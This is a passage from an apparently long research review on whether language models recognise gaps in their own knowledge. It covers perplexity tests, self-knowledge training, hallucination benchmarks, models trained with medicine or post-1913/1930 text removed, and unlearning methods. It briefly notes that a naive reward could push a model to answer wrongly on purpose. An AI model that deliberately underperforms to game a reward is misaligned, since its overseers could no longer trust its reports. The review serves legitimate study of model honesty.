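The complete real prompts appeared at most once in the training text, so the model can't have simply memorised them. It had apparently learned which people, places and actions go together.

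To test whether the model expressed its uncertainty, Chen and colleagues had it answer other questions 30 to 50 times each and counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, whereas an honest speaker would use them more often for unfamiliar questions. The researchers attribute the phrases to a convention of courtesy in the classical texts, where an official often says "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident reply. The model used the formula where it fitted the style, and when asked about something it had never encountered, such as the internet, it invented an explanation.

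The gap between 8.3% and 3.5% is the weaker of the two results. It is an average over seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. They also found the phrases by matching keywords, which is a crude method. During training, the difference in perplexity between real and invented events grew, but the use of these phrases on unfamiliar questions showed no upward trend.

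They then repeated the tests on four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, an English model from 2019, and three sizes of a Japanese model called rinna. Perplexity was significantly higher for invented history in six of the eight models, all except the two smallest Japanese ones. None of the eight expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 model completed a sentence about the population of Mars with 6.6 billion.

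Perplexity is weak evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that the model "knows" that it doesn't know. Researchers calculate perplexity from the model's probabilities, and a high value means only that a text is improbable. A prompt in which someone presents the art of flying would have high perplexity even for a model with no knowledge of history. The experiment does not show that the model represents high perplexity as ignorance or could use it.

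They conclude more broadly that saying "I don't know" when appropriate doesn't emerge from language modelling and takes explicit training. The evidence from Gemma and Claude fits this, since fine-tuning turned a signal of familiarity into refusals in both. But the largest of their eight models had only 1.56 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model, also without fine-tuning, judged its own answers fairly well after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Examples may therefore be enough to draw out the ability in large models, even if the models wouldn't use it unprompted.

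### Training models to report what they know

Several groups have tried to make models report more accurately what they know. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model about each trivia question in two separate conversations, once for the answer and once only whether it knew the answer.

Simply counting how often the two responses match is misleading. A model that gets 90% of the questions right can score 90% by always claiming to know. Park and colleagues therefore used a measure from psychology:

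d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model claims to know the answer when it gets the question right, and the false alarm rate is how often it claims to know when it gets the question wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from the center of the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that claims to know 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a d′ of about 1, which is moderate. A d′ of 0 means its claims carry no information about whether it is right, and 2.5 is close to perfect.

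Of the three commercial models tested, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest simple match rate, at 91%, but the lowest d′, at 0.68, compared with 0.94 for OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini claimed to know 96% of the answers. The models also underestimated themselves. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it didn't know an answer, it still answered correctly in the other conversation 82% of the time. Only 4% of its answers were wrong when it said it knew.

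The same caution applies to *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 models with 36 people. The best model beat the human averages overall, but most models fell well short of people in metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and self-awareness. The benchmark's test of whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge scores how well the model's claims match its results. Because the questions are very hard, a model that gets most of them wrong can score well by always saying it doesn't know.

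Park and colleagues' training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model toward the changes that scored best. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know, and 1 for any answer it denied knowing, whether right or wrong. Rewarding only a match between the claim and the answer's correctness would have encouraged a model to answer wrongly on purpose and say it didn't know every time.

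The method raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, and from 0.04 to 0.92 in a small Gemma model. The gains carried over to prompts that invited the model to reply "I don't know" instead of answering. With these prompts, the Qwen model's replies matched its actual knowledge 78% of the time, up from 60%.

The most revealing test used facts about fictional events. A model first learned some of these facts, then was given self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia only. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. It can't have seen these events in its earlier training, so general familiarity with a topic can't easily explain the improvement. The model seems to have relied on whether it had stored each fact. Direct evidence that models can read their own internal states is still patchy, though. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language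 Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 detected concepts planted in its activations only about 20% of the time.

Park and colleagues note that their models still perform below human standards, even on simple facts. They also point out that an agent needs to judge what it can do with its tools, not only what it can recall, and a trivia test doesn't measure that.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to reward a model without outside information about which answers were correct. The model generated tasks that it classed as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judged each one eight times. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed with the majority. If six of the eight judgements were "feasible", the reward was 0.75.

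After 30 rounds, a Llama model's score on a test of consistent self-assessment had risen from 33.6% to 43.0%, and a Qwen model's from 39.2% to 48.3%. The headline gain of 28% is the Llama model's relative improvement, equal to about nine percentage points. On an independent set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the two models gained 7 and 6 points on a score that combines how many of the relevant questions a model identifies with how often its identifications are correct. Progress had nearly stopped by rounds 25 to 30.

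The weakness of this approach is that it rewards a model for consistent judgements even when they are wrong. A model that wrongly judged a task feasible eight times out of eight would earn the full reward. The models also learned to produce tasks so simple or so complicated that the eight judgements nearly always agreed, and Kale and Dhami had to filter these out. The gain on the independent questions suggests that the models did learn something real, but this training can't correct mistakes that a model makes consistently about itself.

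### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a regular check on whether leading models admit ignorance. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions with open answers. They cover fields such as law, health, business and software. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

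wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In other words, it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models guess far more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the two Astra figures aren't strictly comparable, because in October the firm dropped questions that had become too easy. Models have improved since the test began. At its launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

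A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, answers four wrongly and declines one, its rate is 80%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The firm's other figures show the trade-off in real models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the most of any model, and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% without a full answer. Its rate was therefore roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left 36% without a full answer. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who would act on a wrong answer about a drug dose would be better off with Carbon.

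The rate measures how a model acts on its uncertainty, not how good its internal signal is. Two models could be equally good at estimating their chances of being right but have very different rates because one answers whenever it is at least 20% sure and the other only when it is at least 90% sure. Developers can change that threshold through fine-tuning. Judging the signal also requires knowing how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly, which Park and colleagues' two separate conversations can be used to find out.

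A model can give a wrong answer by inventing a court case or by confidently recalling the wrong one. Only the first is a guess in the ordinary sense, but the test counts both the same way. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that training a model to be more cautious would remove many errors of the first kind but far fewer of the second.

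## Does a model that never saw a subject know that it is missing?

An ordinary language model has scattered gaps in its knowledge, such as an obscure person's birthplace or last month's news. A model that lacks a whole subject is a better test of whether models notice gaps, because researchers know what is missing. Some such models were trained on modern text with a subject filtered out, and others only on text written before a chosen year. Both kinds react differently to the missing material than to familiar material. But in the published examples, they mostly make things up confidently, and none mentions the gap unprompted.

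### Three ways to take medicine out

The closest real counterparts of the biology model without medicine are the models that Rathi and Radford trained. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and used a small classifier to label text as medical or not. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the unfiltered text and on three filtered versions:

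- *Document filtering* discards every document that the classifier judges to be medical.
- *Loss masking* leaves medical tokens in place but skips them when adjusting the weights. The model reads them as context and never learns to predict them.
- *Token removal* replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model doesn't read it either.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. The classifier judged 18% of documents to be medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were actually medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a little medical text remained after document filtering. The token classifier also disagreed with the researchers' reference labels about 11% of the time. Even the most strictly filtered models had therefore seen a little medical text.

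The filtered models had learned very little medicine, though. Rathi and Radford measured each model's loss on medical articles, which reflects how poorly it predicts the next token on average. An unfiltered model could match the loss of the largest token-removal model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities held up. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

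### Confident answers about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models on general conversations and asked them health questions that people often search for online. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. The token-filtered models' answers were three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's, and at least ten times less likely to be correct.

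In these examples, the loss-masked and token-removal models gave wrong answers without indicating that they lacked the relevant knowledge. The unfiltered model said that adults usually get botulism from contaminated food. The loss-masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the token-removal model described it as the formation of a new, larger cell. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model defined a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. It also advised people with lung cancer to clean their lungs regularly and keep them out of the sun.

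The mistakes suggest that the model's fluency came from text the filter kept. That text included psychology, childcare and wellness, from which a model could learn what advice about a personal problem looks like without learning any medicine. The references to bullying and peer pressure probably come from such text. The filter also left the everyday meaning of "cold", which the model used.

Familiar wording can also keep the internal signal from showing that a subject is missing. Chen and colleagues' Classical Chinese model was trained on no text about modern technology. Its perplexity was about 4,300 on a question asking what the internet is and about 4,200 on a question about Bitcoin. It was only 65 on a question about artificial intelligence, lower than the average for the study's invented historical events, and 29.5 on one about outer space, slightly lower than the average for real events.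 Both low-scoring questions used a classical formula for reporting a question and its answer, which probably lowered their perplexity. The model then explained artificial intelligence in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma.

The filtered medical models thus fell short of the middle grade of noticing, which is saying "I don't know" when asked. They could still have had a signal of their ignorance that never showed in their answers, as Chen and colleagues' models did. Rathi and Radford looked for one in the filtered models' activations.

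### What the probes found

A linear probe was fitted to each model, using about two million labelled tokens, to separate medical tokens from all others. The probes did only marginally worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones. The gap was larger for the smaller token-filtered models, but it shrank as the models grew.

That doesn't necessarily mean the filtered models represented medicine as unfamiliar. The probe worked slightly better on the unfiltered model, which was familiar with medicine, so in both cases it may have detected the topic rather than unfamiliarity. A model that has read about hospital budgets and nursing schools has some idea of which words appear alongside medical terms.

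In a second test, Rathi and Radford trained probes on their 61-million-parameter models to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The probes could separate either subfield from non-medical text about equally well in all the models, but they were much worse at telling the two subfields apart in the token-filtered models than in the unfiltered model. This would be expected if the activations mainly marked the text as unfamiliar, since both subfields were equally unfamiliar. The document-filtered models, which had been trained on fragments of both, did not show the same weakness.

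The result would also make sense if the filtered models had only a rough knowledge of topics. Someone who has never studied medicine can usually tell a medical paper from a legal one, but not which of two medical papers is about neurology. The test used only the smallest models, and larger ones might recover the ability to make the finer distinction, as they did the ability to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probes therefore place the filtered models at the lowest grade of noticing, where a model reacts differently to unfamiliar material, and even that depends on the less certain of the two explanations.

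### Teaching the models to refuse

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a developer could make use of the difference. They trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models further to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They repeated this training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

| Training text | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
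|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | the baseline | the baseline |
| Token removal | about twice the baseline | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly below the baseline | no notable increase |
| Document filtering | only slightly more often than ordinary requests | nearly as often as health questions |

The token-removal result surprised the researchers because earlier work on toxic language had suggested the opposite. Models that see less toxic text in training get worse at recognising it, which makes them harder to train to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to vocabulary. Toxic sentences mostly consist of ordinary words, so a model has to understand what the words mean together. Medical text is full of terms that a filtered model has rarely seen, so the model can learn to refuse by distinguishing trained tokens from untrained ones, which is much easier.

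The differences between the methods support this reading. After token removal, a word that occurs only in medical text never enters the model during pre-training, so the model has no data from which to learn a useful representation of it. After loss masking, the model still receives the word as input, which can help it predict the ordinary words that follow. Training therefore encourages the model to represent the word, which makes the boundary between trained and untrained material less distinct. Document filtering makes it less distinct still, because medical terms remain scattered through the documents that pass the filter.

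The result for document filtering is less stable. When Rathi and Radford repeated the experiment with a single refusal token in place of a sentence, token removal again raised refusals well above the baseline, and loss masking matched token removal. But the document-filtered model now refused few ordinary requests and lagged only slightly on the health questions. Its indiscriminate refusals in the first version may have been partly due to learning to write refusals in prose.

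These refusals differ from abstention because the researchers chose the subject and also trained the unfiltered model to refuse the same questions, many of which it could answer. A model could pass by learning the rule "refuse anything about health", regardless of what it knows. The doubled refusal rate suggests that token removal made the rule easier to learn, most likely because the model's activations already distinguished the missing subject from others.

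A cleaner experiment would filter out two unrelated subjects, say medicine and sailing, and train the model to refuse only medical questions. If it then also refused questions about sailing, and an unfiltered model with the same training did not, the model would be responding to the gap rather than the topic. Rathi and Radford removed only medicine, so their results don't show which one a model responds to. They expect a model to have trouble treating several missing subjects differently, because the probes separated neurology from infectious disease so poorly. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted a different response to each subject, but it would make a general "I have not learned this" signal more plausible.

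The study thus gives good evidence that a knowledge gap is detectable in a model's activations, and that training can link this signal to the model's answers. The filtered models did not make this link on their own, and they reached the middle grade only in the sense that researchers trained them to refuse.

### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

Historians and economists have a different reason to want models that lack certain knowledge. A modern model asked what people in 1913 expected of the coming decade has already been trained on accounts of what happened. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from digitised books in Harvard's library. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie,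 a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

For noticing gaps, these models are a natural experiment. They lack everything that happened after their cutoffs, and researchers can list much of what that includes. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines, running from 1700 to 2025, and measured how surprising each one was to the model. They showed it a question asking for its opinion of the event, followed by the description and the year, and scored only the description and year:

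bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token, with the sign reversed. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing that by the length of the text in bytes gives the surprise in bits per byte. A byte is about one letter of English text. If a description is 100 bytes long and the model gives the whole of it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁵⁰, the NLL is 150 × ln 2, or about 104, and the surprise is 1.5 bits per byte. Perplexity uses the same probabilities, but averaging over bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

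TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. The surprise of Llama 3.1, a modern model that was probably trained on text about nearly all the events, stayed roughly flat across the centuries. Levine and colleagues had similarly found, using nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, that Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

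Surprise responds to more than missing events, however. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) tested the measure on a Classical Chinese model whose training text was meant to end at 1840. The test text was a set of year-by-year annals of the Qing dynasty, compiled after 1911. Relative to a modern model, the model's surprise was about 38% higher on the entries for the years after 1840 than on those for the years up to 1820. It rose gradually from a low point in the 1770s, then faster in the 1820s, just after the end of the court records that dominate the model's Qing training text.

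To check whether the missing records were responsible, Liu trained two smaller models, one with the later court records and one without. Adding the records cut the rise in surprise from 33% to 16%, and the two models' scores began to differ in exactly the decade where the added records began. But a third model, trained on nothing written after 1644, scored 17% higher on the entries for the years after 1840 than the model whose training data ended in 1840. Neither model's training data covered those years, so the difference must come from something else, such as familiarity with Qing official prose. A high score can therefore reflect an unfamiliar event, an unfamiliar style, or both.

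Like perplexity, the surprise score is something that researchers calculate from outside, so it puts these models only at the lowest grade of noticing.

### Recalling the past and inventing the future

Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they knew about an event and, if so, to explain it and give the year. They used the 1,744 events that a recent Google model could explain and date correctly, and had the same model mark the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct detail not given in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

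| Model | Strict, before cutoff | Relaxed, before cutoff | Relaxed, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on about 288,000 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, fine-tuned for chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column shows very low leakage, meaning that little knowledge from after the cutoff slipped into the training text. Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to libraries dating serials by their first year, which led the filter to treat later volumes as old. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

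Results on events before a model's cutoff are better evidence of whether it could notice a gap. Even after fine-tuning, TypewriterLM could add a correct detail about only a fifth of the events before its 1913 cutoff, so its ignorance of the First World War would not stand out to it. Talkie did much better on its own period, so a missing subject would contrast more with what it knows.

The test can't show whether either model used that contrast. A model scores zero for an event after its cutoff whether it responds with "I don't know" or a made-up story, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often each happened. Their fine-tuning gave TypewriterLM little practice in admitting ignorance. To avoid teaching it modern ideas, they took the answers from old documents and then had a model write questions to fit them, so the questions came with answers.

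Liu's examples show what a historical model can do instead. When Lüshi-1840 was given the start of a definition of "fire-wheel carriage", a word for the train that Chinese writers began to use in the mid-19th century, it continued that the carriage is so named because it has the force of fire. This is a sensible guess from the parts of the word, but the model stated it as fact. Given the Qing reign names in order up to the one that began in 1821, it continued the list with reigns from the previous dynasty.

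### Does a historical model realise that it is out of date?

*New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, by Landymore, reports that David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's developers, considers the model "basically" unaware that its knowledge stops in 1930. In a tweet, Duvenaud gave two reasons. The first is that Talkie has no system prompt, the standing instructions in which developers often tell a model the date and its cutoff. The second is that models like it are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their cutoff by introspection. This is an informed impression, and the announcement that Duvenaud wrote with Levine and Radford describes no test of the question.

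Talkie's published answers fit the remark. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie describes a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and steamships cross from London to New York in ten days. It calls a second world war unlikely because the madness of 1914 to 1918 has passed, though it adds that old animosities might still start one. These are the forecasts of someone living around 1930. But asking what the world *will* look like in 2026 invites a forecast, so the first answer is weak evidence that Talkie can't recognize that its knowledge is out of date. A better test would be to ask what year it is, how recent its latest newspapers are, and whether anything might have happened since.

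Modern models often have no settled answer to the first of these questions either. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured in two ways which year a model treats as the present. They gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there" and found the year at which it began to prefer "is", "are" or "will" to "was" or "were". They also had it name the current year.

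In 13 base models, the switch in tense came within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. But when prompted for the current year, the base version of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters and data up to December 2023, gave answers that averaged 2016 and varied from prompt to prompt, and it gave each answer a probability of about 6%. After the first round of fine-tuning, it named 2023 every time. So a base model picks up an implicit present from the grammar of its training text, but learns to state the year only when developers train it to respond to instructions.

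A model can also name one year while talking as if it were another. Telling a model in the prompt that it was some other year changed the year it stated in 94.6% of 351 cases, but changed the tense it used in only 1.7%. A system prompt with today's date would probably get Talkie to name the right year, but this evidence suggests the prompt would do much less to stop Talkie from talking as if 1930 were the present.

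A model can also have an implicit present without knowing that it is out of date. The tense test recovers the date at which the training text ends, and a model that takes that date for today has no reason to think it has missed anything. Everything Talkie is missing comes after that date. A model trained without medical texts still reads about nursing schools, whereas almost nothing written before 1931 refers to the 1950s as past.

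Leaks are the exception, because they give Talkie a chance to notice the gap. Levine and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. By combining these, the model could infer that history continued after 1930 and that it has read almost nothing about the later period. Yet the same model told The Decoder's readers that a second world war was unlikely. One answer is not a systematic test, and another user got a prediction of a world war in 1936. Still, nothing in these conversations reaches the highest grade of noticing. Talkie has not been shown to reach the middle grade either, because no one has reported it admitting that it doesn't know about a later event.

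## Does a model that was made to forget know that it has forgotten?

Someone who forgets a colleague's name usually remembers having known it, but a model may not remember having known a fact it was made to unlearn. If it met Sun and colleagues' standard perfectly, it would be as uncertain of the fact as if it had never trained on it. It could know that it lacked the answer, but nothing inside it would show that it had once had one. Real unlearning is imperfect and leaves traces, but there is no good evidence that models use them to recognize that they have forgotten something. Most unlearned models don't even say that they lack the answer unless developers take further steps to make them.

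### Three ways to make a model forget

Gu and colleagues sort unlearning methods into three families, which affect a model's picture of its own ignorance differently.

*Feature randomisation* scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. The best-known method, RMU, picks a random direction u in the model's activations at one layer, then trains the model to reduce

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖a − c·u‖²

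Here a is the activation at a token of forget-set text, and c sets how far training pushes it along the random direction. The retain loss keeps activations on other text close to their original values. When someone asks about the forgotten subject, the later layers get little usable information, but the model still writes fluently. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller taken off the market because of severe heart risks, an RMU model made up a description of it.

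Ordinary training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text. *Gradient ascent* instead increases −log p, which has no upper limit. A model with p at 0.01 has already stopped producing the text, but lowering p to 0.0001 still doubles −log p from 4.6 to 9.2. The training can therefore keep distorting the model long after that point.

A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares p with p₀, the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to the same text:

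NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

If β is 1, this loss is 1.39 when p equals p₀, 0.19 when p has fallen to a tenth of p₀, and 0.02 at a hundredth. Gu and colleagues argue that NPO, like gradient ascent, has no limit, but the loss levels off, so their explanation looks wrong. The damage they measured is real, though. Their NPO model got 53 general-knowledge questions right, compared with 1,591 for the original, and no longer followed instructions. On Vioxx, it printed a string of repeated tokens.

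Gradient ascent also makes a model's confidence misleading. Gu and colleagues found that models trained this way put nearly all their probability on a few tokens, often irrelevant ones, whereas a model that has lost an answer should spread its probability over many possibilities.

*Refusal training* pairs questions about the forget set with stock replies such as "I don't know". It is the only one of the three families that specifies what the model should say instead of the answer, but it does not directly remove the answer. In some of the replies that Gu and colleagues used, the model says it cannot provide information about biological weapons. That sounds more like a policy than an admission of ignorance, and nothing in the training connects the reply to a lack of knowledge.

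### How often unlearned models admit ignorance

Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. The forget set came from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. Zephyr got 65% of these questions right before unlearning, compared with 25% for random guessing.

They then asked about 1,200 of the questions without the options. The *rejection rate* is the share that the model declined to answer or said it was unsure about. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was really sure that it didn't know. The *two-round rejection rate* is the share of all questions that it declined and then stood by:

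two-round rejection rate = rejection rate × share of refusals that survive the follow-up

These are the results for Zephyr. BLUR and ME+GD are two other feature-randomisation methods, and ReVa is the authors' own addition.

| Model | Rejection rate | Two-round rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% |
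| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

The RMU model declined about 16 questions and the original about 22, a difference too small to mean much. Although the RMU model had lost the knowledge, it declined no more often than the model that still had it. Telling the models to refuse when they weren't confident didn't help much. The filtered medical models, which had never learned their missing subject, also answered anyway.

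Refusal training after RMU raised the rejection rate to 63%, and this time the refusals were mostly true, since RMU had already removed most of the knowledge. But when asked whether it was sure, the model stuck to only about two in five of them. It had apparently learned to refuse based on the wording of a question, without recognizing that it lacked the knowledge.

ReVa is based on the idea that the model already has an internal state for not knowing. The researchers wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain. They told the RMU model to be honest about its limits and averaged its activations just before it replied. Then they trained the model again on forget-set text, as in RMU, but pushed the activations toward this average instead of a random direction. About three quarters of the resulting refusals survived the follow-up.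 Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed near 31%, so the knowledge had not come back.

This is the best result in the study, but it has weaknesses. The follow-up counts a "yes" as standing by the refusal, so a model that tends to say yes to everything would score well. A longer test with five rounds of reworded questions avoids this problem. In that test, the ReVa model declined 64% of questions in the first round but only 25% in the fifth. When the multiple-choice questions included an "I don't know" option, the model chose it less than 8% of the time.

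Even a stable refusal wouldn't show that the ReVa model had noticed a gap. The developer chose which text to connect to the state of not knowing, and the training made that connection whether or not the model lacked any particular fact. The resulting refusal is more like those Rathi and Radford trained into their filtered models than like a person searching their memory and finding nothing. However, ReVa does seem to depend on the model having lost knowledge. When Gu and colleagues applied it to a model that had not gone through RMU, the rejection rate stayed around 2% and accuracy didn't change.

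### Choosing "I don't know" for its position

Some gradient-ascent models looked much better on multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option. On Llama-3-8B, the NPO model chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. But it also chose Gu and colleagues' control option, an irrelevant sentence about Californian weather, 71% of the time.

The extra option was always the last of five. Training had taught the model to avoid the answers to these questions, which had always been among the first four options, so only the fifth was left.

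When the researchers shuffled the position of the "I don't know" option, the NPO model chose it 19% of the time and the option about the weather 18%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The figures for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, were 21% and 20%.

The original model chose "I don't know" 10% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 4%, so it at least responded to the difference. After unlearning, the models had more gaps in their knowledge, but the words "I don't know" had less influence on their choices. Tests that give unlearned models an "I don't know" option therefore also need a meaningless option for comparison.

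### Forgetting that ends in an admission

A model made to forget something sometimes admits that it doesn't know it, even without any training on refusals. Sun and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B forget ten historical people, two at a time. They generated 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trained the model to give every option the same probability, while keeping its answers about other people unchanged.

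The model then declined 93% of open questions about the forgotten people, and a Qwen model treated the same way declined 88%. An older method, which buries the facts under false ones, produced refusals only 9% of the time on Llama, and NPO produced none. When asked where the historian Benedetto Varchi was born, the model treated with the older method answered New York City, while the model with flattened probabilities replied that it couldn't find any information on him.

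One likely explanation comes from Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude, in which the model declines to answer by default and recognising a name suppresses that default. If the training stopped Llama from recognising Varchi, the model would decline again, just as it does for an invented name. Nobody has checked this by looking inside these models. The explanation would also account for why unlearning hazardous biology doesn't have the same effect, since biology questions contain many familiar words and no single name for the model to stop recognising.

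There are two reasons for caution. The researchers adjusted the strength of the training until the model replied that it had no information, so they partly selected for the result. The model was also still slightly more likely to agree with true statements than false ones. When they forced it to answer yes or no, it agreed with 78% of true statements about the forgotten people and about 58% to 66% of false ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that clues such as the nationality a name implies explain some of this difference.

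Even at its best, this model treats Varchi as someone it has never heard of. It recognizes that it lacks information about him, but not that it once had that information.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, call the goal "honest ignorance" and define it for models that handle both images and text. The model should have lost the answer, say so, and still answer everything else. They add that the model must not rank the right answer last, because a model that always avoids the right answer still has information about it.

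Their method has separate training objectives for forgetting and for admitting the gap. The first lowers the probability of the forgotten words, using a form of NPO. The second has the model imitate a frozen copy of itself instructed to say the information is unavailable. The copy still contains the information and might reveal it, so the researchers block the forgotten words from its output.

Researchers tested this on invented people with photographs and biographies. A small Qwen model's accuracy on questions about the forgotten people fell from 49% to under 2%, and it reliably said that it didn't know. Random guessing among a few options would be right far more than 2% of the time, so the model either declined to choose or had learned to avoid the correct answer, which the researchers' own definition rules out. A larger Qwen model got 5% right on the main questions but 40% on a second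 test of the same forgetting, down from 61%, so it sometimes said it didn't know things that it did know.

### Lost or only hidden?

A model's "I don't know" is accurate only if the knowledge is gone, and refusal training alone usually doesn't remove it. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained Llama model declined 15% of the open-ended questions, up from 6% for the original, but it got 70.7% right on the multiple-choice version, almost the same as the original's 71.1%. Such refusals make a model worse at describing itself by the standard of Park and colleagues' self-knowledge measure, which compares what a model claims to know with what it gets right.

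Burying a fact under false ones also leaves some of it in place. On five-option questions about the forgotten people, where guessing would score 20%, Sun and colleagues' model with buried facts scored 37% and the flattened model scored 19%.

Whether a model seems to have forgotten can depend on which of its outputs are checked. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. After unlearning, their final answers changed, but sensitive content remained in the reasoning. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), the same model could pass a test of forgetting in one language or script and fail it in another. In such cases, there is no single answer to whether the model knows the fact, so it is hard to say what an accurate self-report would be.

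Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes on models' activations to tell whether a text had belonged to the forget set. The probes succeeded after every major unlearning method tested, even when the model seemed to have forgotten, judging by the usual scores.

To measure how much unlearning had removed, they compared the original model with the unlearned one. Let Y be whether a text was in the forget set, B the original model's activations on it, and U the unlearned model's. The information that each set of activations carries about Y divides into a part unique to that model and a part they share:

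I(Y; B) = unique to B + shared

I(Y; U) = unique to U + shared

Unlearning removed the information found only in the original model (B) and left the information both models share. For example, if the original's activations carry 0.9 bits about whether a text was in the forget set, and the unlearned model's activations still carry 0.7 of those bits, unlearning removed only 0.2 bits.

This doesn't mean that the forgotten facts are still there. The probe detects only that a passage belongs to the forget set, and it might do so from the topic alone. Rathi and Radford's probes could pick out medical text in models that had learned almost no medicine. Models with more shared information were also more vulnerable to attempts to recover the forgotten text, which is stronger evidence and suggests that some of it had survived.

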